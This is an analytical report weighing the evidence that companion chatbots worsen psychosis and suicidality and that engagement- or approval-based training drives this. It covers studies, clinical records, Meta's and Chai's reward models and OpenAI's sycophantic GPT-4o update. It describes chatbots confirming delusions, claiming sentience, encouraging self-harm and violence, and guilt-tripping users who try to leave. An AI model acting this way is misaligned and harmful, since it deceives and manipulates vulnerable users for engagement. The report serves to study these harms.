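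OpenAI asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's full chat history sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district object that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and they propose redacting only the sensitive parts. OpenAI also relies on the history in its defence. According to Infobae, it says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that daily use fell from about 30 messages to about three from November 2025. Outsiders can't check these claims or reconcile the two totals while the history stays sealed. At the hearing on 17 December, Corley was due to consider a request from the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* to unseal the records.

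Character.AI's records may be harder to obtain. The company is now bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A day after that report, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) quotes their statement that the company uses people's chats, health disclosures and patterns of use to "train and improve" its product, among other purposes. This statement supports the proxy reading about as strongly as anything in these filings, but it doesn't establish it, because a company can train a model to imitate its users' conversations without rewarding it for making them longer.

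The archive covers more than 21 million users, including over two million minors, and the company has put it up for sale. By November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the transfer or at least remove children's profiles and private conversations from it, according to UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The only known bidder would gain the right to refuse deletion requests and resell the chats. The attorneys general have good reason to object, but the conversations they most want to protect could also show how often the app's characters harmed children. Researchers would need the court to preserve those conversations under seal.

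## Chat logs, clinical records and estimates of how common the harm is

Some people who believe a chatbot harmed them have given researchers their conversations, so outsiders don't have to rely on the passages that lawyers choose to quote. Psychiatrists have also begun searching hospital notes for mentions of chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published counts from their own traffic. This evidence shows fairly well what happens in bad conversations and roughly how many there are. It is much weaker evidence on whether chatbots increase the number of people who become ill or suicidal.

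### Nineteen people's conversations

The most detailed study of such conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, most of them at Stanford. It covers 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations that 19 people had with chatbots. The participants came from a public survey, the Human Line Project and referrals by journalists. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

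The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a message might do, such as claim that the chatbot is sentient or express suicidal thoughts. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score each message from 0 to 10 against the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. A message received a label if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence and a few others.

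To check the labels, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, three people to a message, without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.613 among the humans. Gemini therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, but it applied too many labels. It added 116 that the humans rejected and missed only eight of the 191 that they applied.

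The results are much more reliable for some codes than for others. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and they did so at least once in all but one of the logs. The 21.2% figure looks reliable, since the human raters confirmed 13 of the 14 such labels they checked. Gemini also labeled 37.5% of messages as cases where the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, but the raters confirmed only four of the 13 they checked. If that small check is representative, the true figure is closer to 12%.

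The sycophancy figures have a similar problem. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 80% in another, but the category is broad, and much of it isn't sycophancy in the sense of flattering people regardless of the truth. Its largest component is positive affirmation, at 65%. It also includes restating what the user has just said, at 36.3%, which good therapists also do routinely.

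The researchers checked messages about suicide and violence more carefully. Two of them read every user message that Gemini had put in those categories and kept 69 that expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 that expressed violent thoughts. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%.

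These percentages rest on very few people. Three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and two sent five or more violent ones. The 9.9% represents about seven cases, and the raters confirmed only three of the ten self-harm facilitation labels they checked. Some replies were still unmistakably harmful. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

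In the study, conversations also went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same relative point. They went on more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Training for engagement could produce this pattern if a model had learned that declarations of love keep people talking. But a user who is already in love will also talk for longer and prompt the chatbot to express love more often. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, which imitation of romantic fiction could also explain.

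We can't use these logs to estimate how common such conversations are, because the 19 people volunteered and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences but didn't come forward. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 contain them because of how the logs were selected.

The logs can't show what caused the harm because there is no comparison group. GPT-4o may have praised everyone this much. If 65% of its replies to people planning holidays also contained praise, praise alone wouldn't explain why these 19 people came to harm, though it might still be dangerous for a few people. Someone could test this by applying the same 28 codes to the logs of equally heavy users who stayed well. The researchers warn that their codes describe what happened to these participants and don't distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

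In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues made one controlled comparison, between newer models' replies and what the original chatbot had written at the same point in the conversation. This can show whether one chatbot behaves better than another in the same situation, but not how the replies affected the person reading them.

### What psychiatrists have written down

Case reports have the advantage that a doctor has examined the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who believed she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages, beginning three months earlier, in which a chatbot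 told her that someone she liked felt the same way and implied that she had supernatural abilities.

In both cases the chatbot plainly made things worse to some degree, or at least said things that no sensible friend would. But the man's psychosis was substance-induced, as the title indicates, and the girl arrived at hospital with a fever, a week of cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia. His substance use or her illness could have produced delusions without a chatbot. At least one published case involves a woman with no history of psychotic illness, a 26-year-old in the United States who became agitated after prolonged chatbot use. Her doctors saw her only after she fell ill, and they couldn't observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

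There are fewer published cases than there may appear to be. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review that tabulates them, lists an expert commentary as case 21 and another review as case 22. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the existing reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explicitly provisional mechanism in which the user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up.

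Searching a whole hospital system's records gives researchers a denominator, which case reports lack. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of a large Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that they found 181 notes on 126 patients and judged that 38 of those patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsened delusions, in 11 patients.

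The service had about 54,000 patients, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), so the 38 make up about 0.07% of them. That share could easily be too low, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient brings it up or the doctor asks, and the doctor thinks it worth recording. It could also be too high, because the researchers looked for notes *compatible* with harm, so a patient who relapsed while using a chatbot could count even if the relapse would have happened anyway. The OECD's summary reports that the study found chatbots can worsen symptoms, which is a stronger conclusion than this design supports.

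Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he says doctors know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems right as medical advice, since a warning has little downside and doesn't require proof. The same page reports a clear rise over time in notes that mention potentially harmful use, but the number of patients using chatbots also rose, as did the number of doctors who had heard about the danger.

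Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and added comparison groups. They searched the records of 215,712 patients from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. Raters judged from the notes that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28. Another 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes.

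The first group is 0.013% of patients, or about one in 7,700. The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions are about one in 4,900. These rates are reasonably close for studies in different countries, but both depend on what clinicians write down.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the ordinary users and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness, which would fit a chatbot triggering psychosis in someone already at risk. The difference could also arise because clinicians ask new and long-term patients different questions. A clinician meeting a psychotic patient for the first time asks about recent changes, but may not ask someone with a 20-year history of schizophrenia about ChatGPT.

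Few of these patients had been healthy before. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode did. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and caused new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and that OpenAI has documented that model's sycophancy. The months after the release make up only about 57% of the period they searched, so the cases cluster there. But chatbot use grew enormously over the same months, and news coverage may have made clinicians more likely to notice such cases. The researchers say their design can't establish causation.

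### Signs of distress across millions of users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people a week in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. These counts can't be added together because some people are in more than one group.

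OpenAI warns that its detection system raises false alarms, and compares it to a test for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, the test will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI doesn't give its system's error rate, so the true numbers could be well below its estimates. They could also be higher, because many distressed people never say anything explicit. Even the clinicians OpenAI hired to grade replies to distressed users agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

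These figures count distressed people regardless of the cause, so a high count isn't evidence that chatbots cause distress. Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose notes describe a chatbot making psychosis worse. OpenAI's is the share of users in one week who may be psychotic or manic for any reason. The two measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's.

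*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a survey of 4,156 readers to estimate how common AI psychosis is. The readers didn't know the survey's subject before they started. Alexander asked whether they or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they reported 77 cases. He assumed that each reader's answer covered 150 people, 623,400 in all, which gives about one case per 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

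The method is crude, and Alexander offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. He tested the method by asking readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers were close to the known rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels). The test supports the assumed number of friends more than it supports the psychosis estimate, because people know their friends' names but often don't know their psychiatric histories.

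Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit at least partly. In 19, the person had a psychotic illness before using the chatbot. Another 19 had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen had become somewhat eccentric without being psychotic, for example by taking up crystals or a private theory of mathematics. Six had become fully psychotic with no known history or risk factor. Counting only these cases, Alexander estimates a rate of one in 100,000 people a year.

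If Alexander is roughly right, the effect would be hard to see in ordinary health statistics. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 3% lifetime risk of psychosis. Spread over 60 years, that is about one first episode per 2,000 people each year, and Alexander's strict rate would raise it by 2%. A hospital would probably never notice such an increase, though it would be a disaster for the people affected, who could number in the thousands.

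### Whether users liked the harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, provides evidence about why harm occurs as well as how often, because it examines how users rated harmful conversations. Training on user ratings should make a chatbot safer if users rate these conversations poorly, but could make it less safe if they rate them highly.

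Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or with actions that go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. They took 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations, and had a stronger Claude model grade the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

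About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning that the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information. In 0.048% there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators because of it. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The problem was concentrated in personal subjects. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

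Claude most often validated false beliefs that users already suspected were true, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and users came back with bigger claims. It seldom invented the beliefs itself. In one group of conversations, people offered coincidences and technical glitches as evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude agreed. The plaintiffs describe the same kind of delusion reinforcement in a different company's product. These conversations come from a sample that nobody volunteered for.

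Sharma and colleagues say their rates aren't high-precision estimates. They checked the grading against human judgements and found that more than 95% of grades fell within one level of the human judgement. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case graded as severe still counts as a success. Moderate cases are presumably much more common than severe ones, so a modest number of these errors could inflate the severe rate considerably.

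The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects.

The ratings also depended on whether users noticed what had gone wrong. The share of thumbs-up was again above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. This matters more for the proxy reading than any of the prevalence figures. Ratings would be a decent proxy for users' welfare if they fell whenever users came to harm. They seem to fail as a proxy in exactly the cases where users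 are most deluded, because a user who believes that Claude has helped them uncover a real conspiracy is grateful for the help.

These ratings should be interpreted cautiously because each one applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. The sample includes only users who chose to give a rating, and nobody knows whether they would have rated a franker reply even higher.

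Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies has the same bias. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude generate up to 32 answers to each, and kept the answer that the preference model scored highest. If the model favoured disempowering answers, choosing from a larger pool should have produced more of them. The rate hardly changed, so the preference model neither worsened the problem nor reduced it.

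This suggests that users' raw ratings are a more dangerous signal than the preference model Anthropic tested. The 0.076% also can't simply be attributed to approval, because Claude confirmed some users' delusions even though this preference model, at least on artificial prompts, didn't particularly reward doing so. Among rated conversations, the share that was flagged rose during 2025, around the time of two new Claude releases. But the rise was gradual, and users were also revealing more vulnerability, so the researchers do not say it is explained by any one cause.

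### How many deaths to expect without any effect

About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to recent World Health Organization estimates. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 200 a day, even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. The real figure will differ somewhat because ChatGPT's users aren't a random sample of humanity, but it is bound to be in the tens of thousands.

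Many of those people would have told ChatGPT how they felt. If only one in ten did, 7,200 families each year could find a conversation about despair from the weeks before a death. The number of known cases, a few dozen, is therefore not in itself evidence that ChatGPT causes any suicides.

They also don't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it raised its users' risk by 5%, there would be 3,600 extra deaths a year, and no list of cases would reveal them among the 72,000. Lawsuits also wouldn't show the 3,600 people saved each year if ChatGPT lowered the risk by 5%.

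To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who use different chatbots. Comparing users with non-users can't isolate it, because lonely or sleepless people may turn to chatbots more. In cases of psychosis, dated chat logs could show whether heavy use began before or after the strange beliefs. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include logs, and for clinicians to ask routinely about AI use.

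The companies could get better evidence, because they already assign users to different versions of a model at random when they run A/B tests. If one version left more people suicidal, comparing the groups should reveal it. But by a standard calculation, reliably detecting a 10% difference in suicides would require about 18 million users on each version for a year. In a trial with 1,000 people, the expected number of suicides over a year is 0.09.

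Signs of suicidal planning are far more common than deaths. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, a company could detect a 10% difference between two versions of a chatbot within a week, with about 1.1 million users on each. But people may confide more in a warmer chatbot without being any more suicidal, so the count could rise while the harm fell. The company would need to check the count against something outside the conversation, such as hospital records from users who agreed to share them.

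Even a clear difference between two chatbots would point to training on approval as the cause only if the chatbots were otherwise identical. OpenAI's faulty update of April 2025 accidentally came close to providing such a comparison. The update may have changed other things too, and OpenAI withdrew it after a few days, which is a short time for a delusion to develop. Still, OpenAI, the only organisation with the data, could compare the rate of crisis conversations before, during and after those days.

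## What the companies trained and tuned their chatbots for

Outsiders could learn more about training by comparing versions of a chatbot if they knew what the company had rewarded in each one. A company may make approval or engagement a training target, by including it in the reward or using it to choose which examples the model learns from. It may also use either as a release criterion, and ship whichever finished version people like or use most. Or it may only have the business aim of getting more people to use its product, as almost every company does. Only the training target and the release criterion count towards the proxy reading, because either can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody at the company wanted one, while a business aim can't until somebody acts on it.

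### Chai's reward model

The company behind Chai, the app the Belgian man in the 2023 case was using, published an unusually frank account of how it kept people talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is, and they describe a three-step method for doing so.

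1. They took GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature. Ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland.
2. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would keep the user engaged. Its data came from 50 million partial conversations on the app, so Chai didn't have to pay raters. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and as a failure if the conversation ended there.
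3. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

The researchers then ran A/B tests comparing the same chatbot with and without a reward model. With a reward model trained on 12 million examples, users sent about 51% more messages per session. In a longer test, they followed new users for 30 days and compared different reward models. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen.

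| What the reward model predicted | Change in messages per session | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper is an unfinished draft with some numbers left blank. In the abstract, conversations are up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the body is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The 30-day results look more reliable, with margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points on the retention figures.

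These results show that "engagement" covers several measures, and that a reward model that improves one may do little for another. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back a month later. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, but a reward model trained to predict this sign of approval had almost no effect on conversation length. A company that denies optimising for one of these measures may therefore still be optimising for another.

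None of the measures shows whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves, which is probably true of most users. But someone in a crisis who can't stop using the app would also count as a success.

Chai's method was also a fairly weak form of optimisation. The reward model chose between replies but didn't change the chatbot that wrote them, and choosing the best of four can make any particular reply at most four times as likely. If the chatbot would encourage a suicidal user once in 1,000 replies, selection could raise that to about four in 1,000. The effect can grow over a conversation, because the chatbot reads each chosen reply before writing the next. Still, the chatbot must already have been able to produce the worst replies, and Chai had trained it on novels. The product combined imitation of fiction with selection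 for engagement, and the paper gives no way to separate their effects on a vulnerable user.

### The early Chai and Replika cases

Williams and colleagues, whose main work is a set of training experiments with simulated users, note that the best-known early cases of a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to do something terrible happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. One was the Belgian man's death, which his widow blamed on his conversations with a Chai character. The other was the break-in at Windsor Castle in December 2021 by a man who wanted to kill the Queen and whose Replika companion had encouraged him. Williams and colleagues add that published screenshots of the Chai conversations resemble what their own models learned to write, and that Chai's engagement work could have caused the behaviour.

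This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the correlation is very weak. It rests on two cases that people remember because they were shocking. Both apps sold friendship and romance, which attract lonely people who are willing to confide, whether or not the company learns from their clicks. There was also little to compare them with, because ChatGPT didn't exist at the time of the break-in and most chatbot companies hadn't disclosed how they trained their chatbots. "Publicly known" therefore excludes an unknown number of companies that did the same thing quietly.

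The timing also only loosely connects the training to the harms. Williams and colleagues cite an August 2024 interview with Replika's chief executive for the company's use of feedback, more than two and a half years after the break-in. Chai's paper appeared in March 2023, the month the press reported the Belgian man's death. The company was running A/B tests in which only some users got the reward model, and nothing published shows whether he was one of them.

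People in the industry had worried about Replika earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that Replika used OpenAI's language model in 2020. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told them that many users fell in love with their companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow such uses, and the two companies eventually parted ways. Krueger says that some of the harm to users was foreseen.

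Her account supports the consumer-safety reading more than the proxy reading. OpenAI had not trained its model for therapy, and the model handled distress badly in her tests. Engagement training is not needed to explain that result. People relied on the model because of the product Replika had built around it.

### Meta's engagement metrics

Meta has since described a more thorough version of what Chai was attempting. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal is to improve users' engagement, and it describes the models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The two metrics it tracks are breadth, or how regularly people use the characters over a week, and depth, or how much people use them if they use them at all.

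A developer can't calculate how changing one sentence would alter next week's usage, so Meta trained on proxies for usage. Annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and a reward model trained on those judgments supplied the main reward. Other networks learned from real users' behaviour. One predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes, and another predicted whether the user would react with a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy and eventually used only these two, to help decide which replies the next model should learn from.

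Meta then tested each new version for a week against the version it would replace. Seven of the eight versions it deployed between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement. One of those seven, version 11, raised engagement depth by 18.2%.

The exception, version 12, is a clear example of Goodhart's law. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But on prompts from Meta's internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%, and in the live test depth fell by 2.9%. After training, the reward model's scores for version 12 no longer tracked what users did. Meta responded by treating any win rate above 65% as a warning.

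Meta caught this because it was measuring engagement independently of the reward model, and engagement dropped. The check can catch a reward model that lowers engagement, but if usage rose while users' lives got worse, every metric in the process would look good. The response metrics that Nie and colleagues list include length, emoji, positive sentiment, wrongful refusals and a "preachy" tone, and none measures how users are doing. Meta also ran safety classifiers and adversarial tests before each release. These can catch a dangerous reply, but they are less suited to detecting when a year of pleasant replies leaves someone isolated.

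This is the strongest available evidence that a large company has trained a chatbot for engagement, and it comes from the company itself. It doesn't establish that the training hurt anyone. Nie and colleagues measured success by their own definition, and they don't report whether later versions flattered people more or handled distress worse than earlier ones.

### Character.AI

Character.AI has published far less, although it was the first of these companies to face a lawsuit over a child's death. The most suggestive statement comes from an investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. When it invested in Character.AI, the firm wrote that companies that connect "user engagement back into their underlying model" would be among the biggest winners in AI (a16z, 2023). It named Character.AI as a company that could do this because it controlled both its models and its relationship with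 customers.

The investor's account shows that someone with money in the company hoped for such a loop, and suggests that the founders were not hostile to the idea, but it doesn't establish what reward the engineers used. The founders' own statements are less specific. In an interview with a16z, Noam Shazeer said that "making stuff up" was not a problem for an AI friend, and asked what standard people hold a comic book to. This may explain why the company was relaxed about characters that told users false things, but he was talking about fiction, not about learning from users. In an August 2024 statement, which Willison quoted on his weblog, the company promised to devote more resources to training after the pretraining stage, but did not name a reward or a target.

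Williams and colleagues also looked into this and, as far as they knew, Character.AI had not disclosed whether it optimised for user feedback. The attorneys general in the bankruptcy case don't name a training target either. The plaintiffs' claims about engagement could be right, but nothing the company has published confirms them. So even the first condition of the proxy reading has not been established for Sewell Setzer's case, which did more than any other to make companion chatbots a public issue.

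### OpenAI's rewards and release decisions

OpenAI's record is the most useful because it contains a training target, a release criterion and a business aim, each with its own evidence.

OpenAI's April 2025 update made approval a training target by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Approval may have been a target earlier too. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, describes learning from such ratings as part of how it normally shapes a model's behaviour, but its longer account calls the signal in the April update "additional". Both statements can be true if earlier models learned from ratings in some other way, such as through the choice of training examples. OpenAI hasn't explained how earlier models learned from ratings, and the answer matters for every case that began before late April.

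OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It said users' ratings had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

The chatbot's behaviour here went against OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the episode fits the proxy reading better than any of the lawsuits do. But OpenAI's explanation is more cautious than the usual retelling. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff found "the culprit", namely that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI itself says that several changes, including those to memory and to the freshness of the data, may each have played a part. It has not published a version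 of the model trained without the user ratings.

OpenAI also used approval as a criterion for release, launching the update because trial users liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise, and staff had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

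If the four employees are right, engagement as well as approval counted in the model's favour. Picking one model from a handful exerts much less pressure than reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model over a great many replies. The choice still mattered here because it went against the judgment of the only people who had noticed the fault.

The investigation also found signs of trouble before and after those few days. By March 2025, Altman and other executives were getting emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company hadn't seen this behaviour before. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored GG, a version from late March. By then Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries those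 included GG. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG came out about two weeks before Adam Raine died, so there is now some evidence, from OpenAI's chief executive, that the model available to Raine in that period was too flattering. This evidence doesn't show why the model was too flattering, and nobody has reported what signals OpenAI used to train it. Raine's conversations about suicide also seem to have begun before GG's release.

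OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) repeats that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the same post says the company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH reportedly did well on this measure, and Chai's reward models achieved their largest gains on it in the 30-day test. No public evidence contradicts OpenAI's denial about time spent, but the denial doesn't cover return visits.

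Whether return visits are a bad proxy for usefulness depends on the user. Some people return to a chatbot because it helps them and others because they feel compelled to, and a return rate counts both. Most of ChatGPT's users probably return because it helps them, so the measure could look healthy while a small number of people were coming back for many hours a day to discuss their delusions.

There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI had a business aim of increasing ChatGPT use. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, had the company hire an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. He says this was controversial among researchers who didn't see why usage mattered. In October 2025 he declared a "Code Orange" and, according to four employees, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot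 wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target gives staff a reason to choose a warmer model, but it doesn't by itself show that they did so or that usage was part of any training reward.

### Behaviour that people wrote in

Training isn't needed to explain some troubling chatbot behaviour, because company staff asked for it. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an animated companion called Ani to its Grok app. In versions of the character's system prompt that became public that summer, xAI instructed the model to play a girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user and to be extremely jealous.

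If Ani's instructions had stayed private, her jealousy would have looked like excellent evidence for the proxy reading. Jealousy plausibly keeps people talking, so an outsider could easily have concluded that training on engagement had produced it. The transcripts in the lawsuits seldom include the system prompt, so it is similarly hard to tell whether training or instructions caused the behavior they record. xAI may have wanted a jealous character to increase use of the app, but in that case the idea that jealousy holds people's attention came from a person rather than from training.

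Meta's internal rules are a less clear example. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say and allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. People were clearly at fault for the rules, but the rules only permitted such replies, so they can't fully explain why a character would write one. Other possible causes are the user's choice of character, the romances in the training data, and the engagement training that Meta was carrying out on its characters in the preceding year. That training could easily have combined with the permissive rules by rewarding replies that the rules no longer excluded.

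### What companion apps say when users leave

Outsiders can also examine the finished products for signs of engagement-seeking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looks at how the apps reply when a user says goodbye, because a reply that tries to stop someone from leaving helps the app's usage figures more obviously than it helps the user.

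They tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Two people judged whether each answer was manipulative. In typical examples, the chatbot accused the user of leaving too soon, claimed that it would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In others, the character grabbed the user's arm.

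| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish, as in the paper's headline figure, and about 31% with it. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose. It gave no manipulative replies in 200, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. A companion chatbot therefore doesn't have to manipulate users to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues say this supports their view that a company's intentions shape how its app behaves. They may be right, but the evidence is a single app, which differs from the others in its model, instructions and characters as well as its purpose.

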